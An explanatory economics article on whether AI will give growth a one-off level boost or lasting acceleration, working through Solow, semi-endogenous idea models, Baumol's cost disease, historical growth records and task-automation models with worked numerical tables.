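# Will AI give economic growth a one-off boost or make it keep accelerating?

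## What is the difference between a one-off boost and lasting faster growth?

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually measure it by gross domestic product (GDP) per person, adjusted for inflation. In the United States, this figure has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

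Artificial intelligence (AI) could disturb that trend in two ways. Machines that take over some of people's work might make the economy richer once, after which growth goes back to 2%. Economists call this one-off boost a level effect because the level of output stays higher than it would have been, but the growth rate does not. Or AI might speed up the process that makes economies richer. Growth could then settle at a higher rate, or it could accelerate, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

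### Four paths from the same start

The table shows 30 years of growth in a hypothetical economy that produces 100 per person today, both on its trend of 2% a year and under four alternatives.

| Path | Growth rate | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 2% throughout | 122 | 149 | 181 |
| One-off boost | 3% for ten years, then 2% | 134 | 164 | 200 |
| Permanently higher rate | 3% throughout | 134 | 181 | 243 |
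| Type I explosion | 2% in the first year, then 0.2 points more every year | 133 | 215 | 418 |
| Type II explosion | 2% at first, quadrupling whenever output doubles | 129 | 224 | infinite from year 25 |

The terms "Type I" and "Type II" growth explosion come from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019). In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite within a finite time.

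After ten years the four alternatives lie between 129 and 134. A decade of 3% growth would therefore reveal very little about which path the economy was on, and recessions and revisions to the statistics would make it even harder to tell. The one-off boost becomes identifiable only when growth falls back, after which output stays about 10% above trend permanently. The absolute gap still widens, from 12 at year 10 to 19 at year 30, because 10% of a larger economy is a larger amount.

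On the Type II path, output takes 18.75 years to double for the first time. Growth is then four times as fast, so the second doubling takes 4.7 years, the third 1.2 years, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 25 years. More generally, if the growth rate is proportional to output raised to some power k, output becomes infinite after 1/(k × the starting growth rate) years. With a starting growth rate of 2%, that is 25 years if k = 2 and 500 years if k = 0.1. So a Type II result doesn't on its own imply dramatic growth in the next few decades, because the date depends on k and the starting growth rate.

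Trammell and Korinek (2020), in their survey of the models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal growth at a constant rate. They interpret the explosions in these models as describing a limited period, which lasts until land, energy or something else runs short.

Forecasts often combine these paths. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives two examples that start from trend growth of 2.07% a year. In the first, a pure one-off boost, AI adds 7% to GDP over ten years, as Goldman Sachs estimates, and growth returns to trend in 2036. In the second, growth rises in a straight line to 18% a year by 2045 and then stays there, so an acceleration ends in a permanently higher rate. By 2045, output is about 1.6 times its starting level in the first example and more than six times in the second.

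Growth forecasts are often easier to judge when converted into levels of output. At the 2% trend rate, output per person rises 35% in 15 years. Doubling it in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise takes 16.6%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade; 15 years at 30% would multiply output by 51. One can then ask what people would be consuming 51 times as much of, and who or what would be making it. A one-off boost can also be large. If an economy became ten times richer in 15 years and then went back to 2% growth, that would still be a level effect, because growth would have returned to its earlier rate.

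### Why more machines are not enough

The standard account of growth goes back to Robert Solow. In the 1950s the leading models, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, implied that a country with surplus labour could double its growth rate by doubling the share of income it saved. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalls finding this implausible.

The alternative appeared in 1956, when Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, let firms vary the mix of capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and labour. Write k for capital per worker and y for output per worker. A common form of the relation between them is

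y = A · k^α

where A is the level of technology and α is capital's share of income, about one third in rich countries. Because α is less than 1, capital has diminishing returns. Doubling the capital per worker raises output by 26%, and a worker needs eight times the capital to produce twice as much.

People save a fraction s of output and invest it. Meanwhile the labour force grows at some rate m, and every new worker needs equipment. So capital per worker changes each year by

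s · y − m · k

Output here is net of the cost of replacing worn-out capital. The second term grows in proportion to capital per worker, k, and the first grows more slowly, so at some point they are equal. Capital per worker rises when it is below that point and falls when it is above. Once it reaches that point, output per worker stops growing unless there is technical progress.

Suppose now that the country doubles its saving rate. With α at one third, this gives a one-off boost that eventually leaves output per worker 41% higher than it would otherwise have been. Output per worker grows faster during the transition, perhaps for decades, and then growth returns to the old rate.

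The same goes for a single improvement in technology. If A jumps by 10%, say because a new tool makes every firm more productive, output immediately rises by 10%. Some of the additional income goes into new capital, which raises output further, to about 15% above the old path, where it stays. A single invention, however useful, raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Lasting growth requires continued improvements, which must come at a permanently faster pace to raise the growth rate for good.

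How much of past growth came from technology and how much from capital? Growth accounting answers this by subtraction:

growth of output per worker = growth of A + α × growth of capital per worker

Statisticians can observe everything except A, which is called total factor productivity (TFP). They calculate its growth as the part of output growth that the other terms don't explain. If output per worker and capital per worker both grow by 2% a year, capital accounts for about 0.7 percentage points of the output growth and TFP for the other 1.3.

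Solow made this calculation for the United States and found that output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949. He attributed seven-eighths of the increase to technical change in the broadest sense and the remaining eighth to capital, which was less than he had expected. Edward Denison later split up the residual. Output per employed person grew by 1.7% a year between 1929 and 1982, and Denison attributed 64% of that to the advance of knowledge and 30% to better education. The full list of contributions adds up to 100% only because some, such as shorter working hours, were negative. Because the residual is calculated by subtraction, it also includes every error in the other numbers, and Solow asked readers to trust only the rough magnitudes.

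If anything, growth accounting understates technology's contribution. In the Solow model, capital per worker keeps growing only because technology keeps raising the incomes people save from. TFP growth of 1.3% a year, together with the capital growth it causes, is enough to produce the whole 2%.

All this depends on diminishing returns to capital. In an AK economy, where production needs no labour and output is proportional to capital, a higher saving rate raises growth permanently, because machines build more machines and nothing runs short. In a 2001 addendum to the lecture, Solow called this proportionality a "pinpoint assumption" with little evidence behind it. Growth from saving alone fades away if output rises even slightly less than proportionally with capital, and explodes if it rises more than proportionally. Solow's objection was fair for a description of the twentieth century,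 but much of the argument over explosive growth is about whether AI could make the assumption true.

### Where better technology comes from

Solow's model takes technological progress as given. Later models explain it, starting from a difference between ideas and capital. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares a computer with the code of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same code at the same time, so someone only has to write it once. Economists call goods like the code nonrival.

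Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount of capital per person. A company can double a factory's output by building a second factory with the same machines and number of workers, without having to invent the product again. If the stock of ideas grows too, output more than doubles.

The idea production function describes how ideas come about:

new ideas per year = S^λ · A^φ

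A is now the stock of existing ideas, measured by how productive they make a worker, and S is research effort, for instance the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplication. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, but at λ = 0.5 they find only 41% more, because some are working on the same thing. The exponent φ captures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, existing ideas help researchers find new ones. If φ is negative, each new idea takes more work because the easy ones have already been found.

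Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g = S^λ / A^(1−φ)

As long as φ is below 1, the denominator grows with every discovery. A fixed number of researchers therefore produces ever slower growth. For g to stay constant, the top and the bottom of the fraction have to grow at the same pace. If research effort grows at rate n, this means λn = (1 − φ)g, or

g = λn / (1 − φ)

Economists call growth semi-endogenous when it comes from deliberate research but lasts only as long as research effort keeps growing. In the very long run, that has required a growing population.

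Jones finds US data roughly consistent with φ = −2 if λ = 1, so that 1 − φ is 3. Research effort then has to grow by 6% a year to keep ideas growing by 2%. If the number of researchers doubled overnight and then kept growing by 6% a year, idea growth would jump from 2% to 4%. But growth would be down to 3% by the time the stock of ideas was 10% above its old path, and back at 2% when the stock was 26% above it. Doubling the world's research effort would therefore give the stock of ideas a one-off boost of 26%. An AI system that made every scientist twice as productive and then stopped improving would have the same effect.

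*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research and likens efficiency gains, which let more AI researchers run on the same hardware, to population growth. Without these gains, the number of AI researchers in the model is fixed, and a fixed population of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth, whether they are humans or AIs.

If φ equals 1, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth, and a growing number produces accelerating growth. If φ is above 1, even a constant number leads to a Type II explosion. Trammell and Korinek infer that φ has been below 1 in the past, because the number of researchers has grown for a long time while productivity growth has been flat or falling.

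Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of US growth since 1950, and attributes the rest to longer schooling, better allocation of talent and resources, and a rising share of people in research. None of these can rise forever, so they are level effects, which raise income without permanently raising its growth rate. Enough of them in a row look just like steady 2% growth, which makes it hard to infer the long-run rate from the historical record.

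### Substitution and weak links

AI will be much better at some tasks than at others, at least for a while. How much that matters depends on how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, people buy σ% more of it relative to the other.

Imagine an economy with two equally important tasks, diagnosis and nursing, say. It starts with one unit of each and produces an output of 1. Then AI multiplies the amount of diagnosis, and nursing stays as it was. (The formula is the usual one with constant σ and equal weights.)

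| σ | Output with 10 times the diagnosis | With 100 times | With unlimited diagnosis | Share of spending on diagnosis, at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit | 91% |

At σ = 0.5, more diagnosis can at most double output. Nursing is then a weak link, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output. At σ = 1, more diagnosis can raise output without limit, though less than proportionally, and output would still be zero without any nursing. At σ = 2, the economy could still produce output with no nursing.

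The last column shows why an astonishing technology can take up a small part of the economy. When σ is below 1, the abundant thing becomes so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, which took up a large part of people's budgets when it was scarce but doesn't now that it is plentiful. But factory goods were good substitutes for handmade ones, so their share grew as they became abundant.

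Capital and labour are two such inputs. The revised *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) says the elasticity of substitution between them is at most 1 today. If it is below 1, adding capital alone can raise output only up to a limit, as with the diagnoses in the first row.

William Baumol had already described the consequences for growth in 1967. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising, such as manufacturing, and activities where it hardly can. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce that. Yet musicians' wages have to roughly keep up with factory wages, or people would stop working as musicians. So the quintet keeps getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

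The effect on growth depends on demand. As some products become more expensive, people buy less of them until they are luxuries. Baumol's examples are stately homes and hand-worked furniture. People keep buying others, such as education, and these employ a growing share of workers. Suppose half of all workers start in each of two sectors, productivity rises by 4% a year in one and not at all in the other, and people always consume the two products in fixed proportions. By Baumol's formula, the economy grows by 2% a year at first. After 30 years, 77% of workers are in the stagnant sector and growth has fallen to 0.9%. After 60 years, growth is 0.3%, even though productivity in the other sector is still rising by 4% a year. Aghion and colleagues write that growth may be held back by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

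The example assumes fixed proportions, which is the extreme case. The split between the two sectors is also less permanent than the example suggests. Recordings let one performance reach many more listeners, which a quintet could not do by playing faster. If a machine learned to nurse, nursing would move from the sector with slow productivity growth to the one with fast growth.

### The facts that any model has to fit

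Economists can use these tools to build models that predict almost any future, so they use the past to constrain them. They usually summarise the past with a list of regularities that Nicholas Kaldor drew up in 1961. As Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi restate them in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (2019), output per worker and capital per worker grow at rates that show no trend. The return on capital, the ratio of capital to output and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital also show no trend.

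Machines have been replacing human labour for two centuries. In the simplest model of automation, where σ = 1, each newly automated task raises both capital's share of income and the growth rate. Aghion and colleagues reject this model because neither rose for most of the twentieth century. If σ is below 1 and capital accumulates without further automation, capital's share should shrink towards zero, but that didn't happen either. A credible model of AI has to explain why so much past automation left capital's share and the growth rate roughly unchanged before it predicts what more automation will do.

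The facts are approximate, since labour's share of income has slipped in recent decades and productivity growth has slowed. They also cover only the industrial era. Trammell and Korinek call constant growth a recent anomaly. They point out that global growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to insist that it cannot do so again.

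## Did earlier transformative technologies raise growth for good?

Since 1870 the United States has adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet, yet its income per person has stayed close to a trend line of 2% annual growth. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) puts the average at 2.03% between 1870 and 2007. Even after the Great Depression, income eventually climbed back to the old line. This is the best historical evidence that AI will give the economy a one-off boost at most.

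The line is less straight than it looks on a graph covering 150 years. Growth averaged 1.76% a year before 1929 and 2.23% afterwards. It reached 2.50% between 1950 and 1973, then dropped to 1.82% until 1995. Part of the increase after 1929 comes from changes in how statisticians measure prices and investment. If all of the increase is real, it made Americans 43% richer in 2007 than they would have been at the earlier growth rate. So a technology could have permanently raised growth by a few tenths of a percentage point, and we couldn't tell from these data. But a lasting rise to 4% or 5% would be obvious, and there wasn't one.

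Other countries' incomes have strayed much further from any trend. Japan's income per person reached 86% of the American level in 1995 and then fell back to 75%, which Fernald and Jones find hard to reconcile with standard growth theory.

### Two readings of a straight line

Perhaps new technologies don't affect the growth rate, and whatever does has stayed the same. Electricity and computers would then have been how the economy kept growing at 2% in their day. If so, AI will play the same role in the 2030s, and growth will stay at 2%.

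In a talk in May 2026, Jones suggested that the great inventions may instead have kept growth from slowing down. This is worth taking seriously because so much else had to rise to keep growth at 2%. The table shows two estimates of the sources of US growth since 1950, in percentage points per year.

| Source of growth | Fernald and Jones (output per hour) | Jones (output per person) |
|---|---|---|
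| More schooling and skills | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | – | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent and resources | not estimated | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Growing population | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Jones calls the second column a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the split between its last three rows is partly assumed. Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and each extra year made a worker perhaps 5% to 7% more productive. Young Americans' schooling has levelled off since the 1990s. Research effort in the advanced economies grew by 4.2% a year between 1950 and 2007, or about tenfold overall, while the stock of ideas grew by only 1.6% a year.

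That is what one would expect if ideas were getting harder to find, and it favours Jones's reading. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, also estimate that most productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if automation had stopped that year. But the comparison always depends on a model, because nobody can observe how the United States would have grown without electrification.

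If Jones is right, AI could matter a great deal even if growth stays at its usual rate. For example, if growth would otherwise fall to 1% a year as schooling and research level off, but AI kept it at the usual 2%, people would be 28% richer after 25 years than they would have been without AI. Jones describes this view as pessimistic but possible.

His reading also removes a reason to expect 2% growth in particular. If inventions had no effect on the growth rate, even a bigger invention wouldn't change it. But if growth has stayed near 2% because rising research effort happened to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, a technology that added much more to research than earlier ones did could push growth above 2%. Fernald and Jones warned in 2014 that even the recent past could be a poor guide to the future, partly because AI might replace workers.

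### The computer surge of 1995 to 2004

Information technology did visibly raise US growth, for about ten years. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, gives these averages for the growth of output per hour of work:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% |

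Ten years of 2.8% growth instead of 1.5% left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth then fell to slightly below its rate before the surge, which is close to the pattern a one-off boost would produce. The fall began before the recession, so the financial crisis doesn't explain it. According to the research Syverson draws on, both the surge and its end were due to the production and use of information technology.

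Some economists suspected that the slowdown was an illusion because the statistics might not count the gains from smartphones and social networks, which people used for hours a day at little or no cost. Syverson calculated that without the slowdown, US output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. The most generous estimate of the internet's value to consumers was less than a third of that. Productivity in the digital industries would have had to rise by 363% in eleven years to produce the missing output. The slowdown also occurred in at least two dozen other advanced economies, and it was no worse in those that relied more on digital technology. None of these tests is decisive alone, but together they make it hard to believe that measurement error explains most of the slowdown.

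It is less clear whether the boost was over for good. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, regards the surge as an aberration in a long period of slow growth. Syverson points out that the gains from electricity and the combustion engine came in several waves, so computing could produce another. It hadn't done so by 2018, as output per hour had grown by only 0.8% a year since 2010.

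### Why the gains take decades

Electricity was slow to raise productivity. According to the history site HNN, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. The economic historian Paul David explained why in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*.

A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed. Owners stacked the factory on several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then spread the machines out on one floor, in whatever order suited the work.

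But that required a new building. David, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, blames the delay largely on how unprofitable it was to replace serviceable factories designed for steam and water power. Motors didn't reach half of their potential use until the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations, and productivity growth didn't pick up until then.

Companies adopting computers or AI face a similar problem, because they have to retrain staff and redesign their processes. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this work distorts the statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and it moves ten of them off production for a year to redesign the business. Measured output falls to 90, although all 100 are doing useful work. If the redesign then raises output to 110, the statistics show a 22% jump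 in productivity with no apparent cause, because they didn't count the redesign as an investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

This could mean that a disappointing decade is the start of a boom. For computers, however, the correction is modest. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find that TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year after 2004, far too little to cancel the slowdown. Most of the gap had already opened by 2004, so the correction also raises growth before then.

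The dip in productivity is partly real, not just a result of how it is measured. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used data on US manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 and found that AI at first made them less productive. Unfinished goods piled up, and the firms bought robots and shed workers. Early adopters that got through this phase later grew faster on average. That is encouraging, but leaving out the firms that didn't get through overstates AI's benefits.

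Delays also make a boost harder to see. A technology that eventually makes the economy 30% richer adds 2.7 percentage points a year to growth if it spreads in ten years. If it takes 50 years, which is how long Jones thinks electricity and computers needed to change the economy, it adds only half a point. A large one-off boost could then easily look like no boost at all, or like a slightly higher permanent growth rate.

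### A hundred million times the computing power

Slow adoption can't fully explain why computers haven't raised growth, because they have had half a century to spread. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, which is growth of about 42% a year. Over the same period, income per person has grown 2% a year and not quite tripled. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) asks whether anyone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have predicted unchanged growth. Probably very few would have.

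Computing has also remained a small share of the economy. In Jones's data, information technology has accounted for roughly 3% to 4.5% of US value added since the mid-1980s. The quantity of computing has grown greatly, but its price has fallen almost as fast.

It is a little surprising that computing's share didn't shrink. In the example of diagnosis and nursing, with σ at 0.5, diagnosis took up only 1% of spending once there was 100 times as much of it. With 100 million times as much, its share would be practically zero. Computing's share probably didn't shrink because people kept giving computers new tasks as they became cheaper, such as payroll early on, then typing, and later photography and maps. Computers' improvement at the tasks they already did lowered their share, while the additional tasks raised it.

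Computers improved enormously for 50 years while growth stayed at 2%, which is a reason to doubt that AI will transform growth within a few years. But computers left many tasks to people. Jones notes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, while someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI can make some of those decisions. If it made nearly all of them, the precedent would no longer apply, and Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

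### The case for acceleration

The technologies of the Industrial Revolution, taken together, raised growth, and it has stayed far above its earlier rate for two centuries. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that the world economy grew by about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, 2.1% a year between 1870 and 1913, and 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973. A graph that begins in 1870 leaves out the largest change in growth on record.

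Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people, until income per person fell back to near subsistence. The larger population also included more potential inventors, who improved technology further, and the cycle began again.

The idea production function shows when this loop leads to acceleration. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology lets the land feed η% more people, and research effort is proportional to population. Then S in the formula g = S^λ / A^(1−φ) grows with A, and the growth rate of ideas becomes

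g = constant × A^(λη − (1 − φ))

Growth accelerates if λη is greater than 1 − φ, meaning that each improvement supports enough additional people to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Kremer's simplest version sets λ and φ to 1, so twice as many people produce twice the growth rate. If ideas had always been as hard to find as in the modern United States, where 1 − φ is about 3, a 1% improvement would have had to feed more than 3% more people for growth to accelerate.

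Kremer found that population growth rose roughly in line with population until the 1960s. He also used a natural experiment from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which matches their order by size. The people of Flinders Island had died out. The pattern is striking, but there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals their inhabitants could domesticate.

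Kremer treats the acceleration of growth as continuous, but Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, sees it as a series of jumps. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides history into three modes, hunting, farming and industry, each with its own roughly constant growth rate. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters and about every 900 years among farmers. In the industrial era it has doubled every 15 years or less. After another jump of similar size, it would double within days or weeks. Hanson rightly presented this as only weak evidence, since it extrapolates from two transitions. On this view, 2% growth in income per person is normal for an industrial economy, and AI would accelerate growth only if it started a new mode.

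David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead fitted a single accelerating process to 12,000 years of estimates of world output. The model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) includes random shocks, so it yields a range of possible futures. Its growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power of about 0.55, so growth rises by almost half whenever output doubles. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman didn't offer this as a literal forecast, and growth since the 1970s had been slower than the model predicted. The 2047 date depends on growth first catching up with the model, because an economy that started at 3% annual growth and followed the same rule would take about 60 years to reach infinite output.

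Smooth curves of this kind can fit the past very well and still fail as forecasts. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) fits one to Maddison's figures for the years 1000 to 1955 and finds steady acceleration, with no take-off around the Industrial Revolution. The curve for world output in a later preprint, *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018), implies growth of 0.1% in the year 1000, 0.6% in 1800 and 3.4% in 1950, but also infinite output in 1979.

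All of these estimates rely on weak early data. Nobody measured GDP in the year 1000, so scholars estimate the population from scattered evidence and often assume that income was close to subsistence. That assumption makes the output series little more than the population series multiplied by a constant. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), though sympathetic to the acceleration hypothesis, accepts that there is reasonable debate about how reliable the figures are and how well models of gradual acceleration fit them. The choice between Hanson's jumps and Roodman's curve depends heavily on whether growth was already rising during the thousands of years before 1500, the period for which the figures are weakest. Growth was certainly much faster after the Industrial Revolution than before it.

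A more serious objection is that Kremer's loop has broken. It needs richer societies to have more children, and for more than a century they have tended to have fewer. World population growth peaked in the 1960s, and the growth rate of world output stopped rising at around the same time. *Explosive growth from AI automation* connects the two by arguing that if ideas come from people, slower population growth should eventually slow output growth. On that account, the lack of acceleration over the past 60 years doesn't refute Kremer's mechanism, because higher incomes were no longer raising population growth.

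AI could replace that half. If machines could do the work of people, including research, an economy could turn extra output into extra workers by building more machines, without waiting 20 years for children to grow up. *Explosive growth from AI automation* counts the fit between this theory and history as "moderately strong evidence" for explosive growth, provided that AI is a suitable substitute for human labour. The historical data can't show whether AI will meet that condition, because no earlier technology has.

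## What happens if AI automates the production of goods and services?

Economists have modelled what would happen if machines became a good substitute for human labour. The best-known models come from Aghion and colleagues, who treat AI as the latest stage in a process of automation going back to the spinning jenny. The models below take technical progress as given and leave aside the possibility that AI also does research.

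### Zeira's model

Joseph Zeira published the simplest version in 1998. Making anything requires many tasks. People do some of them and machines do the rest. With σ = 1, total output is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by their importance. This is Solow's formula with a new interpretation. The exponent α is still capital's share of income, but it now rises whenever a machine takes over a task.

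If technology A improves at rate g, output per worker eventually grows at

g / (1 − α)

Growth is faster than g because, as in Solow's model, better technology also leads to more investment.

In Zeira's model, a wave of automation raises the growth rate permanently, even if no further automation follows. With α at one third and g at 1.33%, growth is 2%. If machines took over enough tasks to raise α to one half, growth would rise to 2.7%. At α = 0.9, it would be 13%.

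The prediction that automation raises both growth and the capital share contradicts the Kaldor facts, which are that both have been steady. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest two possible explanations. People may have invented new tasks as fast as machines took over old ones, or Baumol's cost disease may have offset the effect of automation.

### Why automation acts like extra workers

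Aghion and colleagues build their own model on Baumol's idea by setting σ below 1, which makes every task essential. Machines do a share β of the tasks. If firms spread capital and labour evenly, each automated task gets K/β units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − β) units of labour. Leaving out other technical progress for now, output is

Y = [β · (K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − β) · (L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

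At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to

Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

Suppose 100 workers do 100 tasks, one each, and machines take over 50 of them. Each remaining task now gets two workers, so it holds output back half as much, and there are only half as many such tasks. At σ = 0.5, the same 100 people are now worth as much as 400. In general, automation multiplies labour by

(1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ))

Automation has the opposite effect on capital. The same machines have to cover more tasks, so each task gets fewer of them, and capital's multiplier, β^(−1/(1−σ)), falls as β rises. Aghion and colleagues call this surprising, since one might expect automation to make capital more productive. But when tasks are weak links, automation helps by relieving the scarce input, labour. It therefore raises output only if capital is more plentiful per task than labour, meaning that K/β is greater than L/(1 − β).

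The next table shows the effect at σ = 0.5 when the capital stock is worth three years of output. That ratio stays constant if people invest 21% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year and the economy grows by 2% a year.

| Tasks automated (β) | Labour multiplied by | Output per worker (no automation = 1) | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 50% | 4 | 3.7 | 8% |
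| 75% | 16 | 13 | 19% |
| 90% | 100 | 73 | 27% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 6,700 | 33% |

Most of the gain comes late in automation. Raising the share of tasks automated from 90% to 99% multiplies output by 92, more than all the earlier automation did. These numbers depend on σ and on the assumption that all tasks are equally important, so they can't be used to estimate how much a particular AI system would add to output.

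What automation does to growth depends on the path that β takes.

### If automation stops

Suppose AI raises β, the share of tasks done by machines, from 50% to 60%, and automation then stops. If other progress makes workers 2% more productive each year, output per worker ends up 50% above its old path and then grows at 2% again. This is a level effect, unlike in Zeira's model, because the remaining 40% of tasks still need people.

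If automation is the only source of progress, growth falls to zero once automation stops. This more worrying kind of plateau seems plausible, because Jones and Tonetti estimate that most productivity growth since 1950 depended on continued automation.

A one-off boost can also be enormous. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) point out that society may reserve some jobs, such as priest, judge and lawmaker, for people even when machines could do them. If people kept 1% of all tasks, growth would eventually return to its old rate, but an economy that started at 90% automation would first become 92 times richer. Even at 15% growth a year, this would take more than 30 years.

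### If a constant fraction of the remaining tasks goes each year

Now suppose machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, so that β approaches 100% but never gets there. In an economy with no automation, that is one task in a hundred in the first year. Once machines do 90% of the tasks, it is one in a thousand. Growth doesn't slow down, however, because the workforce keeps concentrating on fewer tasks. If θ is the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, labour's multiplier grows at

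θ / (1 − σ)

At σ = 0.5 and θ = 1%, that rate is 2% a year, and output per worker eventually grows just as fast. Automation alone can therefore produce the steady growth of the past 150 years, even if the machines themselves don't improve.

Aghion and colleagues simulate such an economy for 500 years, starting with no automation. Growth settles at 2%. Capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at about one third, even though machines end up doing nearly all the tasks. Labour still gets the other two thirds because the tasks people do are expensive and the automated ones are cheap. In the table's example, when machines do 90% of the tasks, spending on the average human task is about 24 times spending on the average automated one. When a machine takes over a task, spending on it falls sharply, much as the shares of agriculture and manufacturing in GDP fell as those sectors mechanised.

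Capital's share settles at

(capital / annual output)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

which is one third if σ is 0.5 and capital is worth three years of output. If AI permanently raised θ, both the growth rate and capital's share would be permanently higher. Here are the long-run values if people keep investing 21% of output:

| Remaining tasks automated each year (θ) | Growth per year | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
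| 0.5% | 1% | 29% |
| 1% | 2% | 33% |
| 2% | 4% | 43% |
| 4% | 8% | 62% |
| 8% or more | 16% | 100% |

At 16% growth, the limit becomes how fast people can build machines, rather than how many tasks the machines can do. The economist Pascual Restrepo pointed out this limit to Aghion and colleagues. If automation is too fast for investment to keep up, the economy becomes an AK economy, even though people still do a few tasks.

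If AI instead doubled the pace of automation, θ, to 2% for only ten years, output would end up about 22% above its old path and growth would return to 2%. So growth stays higher only if the faster automation continues.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If they instead took over one percentage point of all tasks each year, the automated share would rise steadily, but the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year would grow, from 2% when half were left to 10% when a tenth was left. Growth would keep accelerating until it hit the limit, and people would have no tasks left within a century.

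The model also fits the past less well than the long-run result suggests. Capital's share was already about one third in the twentieth century, when people still did much of the work. In the example with θ at 1%, the share reaches only 13% after 100 years and 25% after 200. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is why they develop the next version of the model.

### If the machines also improve

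Besides taking over more tasks, the only kind of progress considered so far, machines also get better at tasks they already do. Farmers, for example, went from the plough to the tractor to the combine harvester. This kind of progress upsets the balance that keeps growth and income shares constant. A theorem by Hirofumi Uzawa shows that for both to stay constant, technical progress has to work like an increase in the number of workers. An economy can build more machines as it gets richer, but it can't produce more workers in the same way, so progress has to make up for the shortage.

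Aghion and colleagues therefore simulate an economy in which general technology A improves by 2% a year, and machines take over tasks at exactly the pace that keeps capital's share of income constant. Output then grows at

growth of A + β × growth of capital

If capital grows about as fast as output, this comes to 2% / (1 − β), or 2.7% when machines do a quarter of the tasks and 4% when they do half. In the simulation, growth rises at an increasing pace for the 150 years that automation lasts, staying between about 2% and 5%. Automation then stops before the last task, so β stays constant and growth drifts back towards the 2% that comes from A alone.

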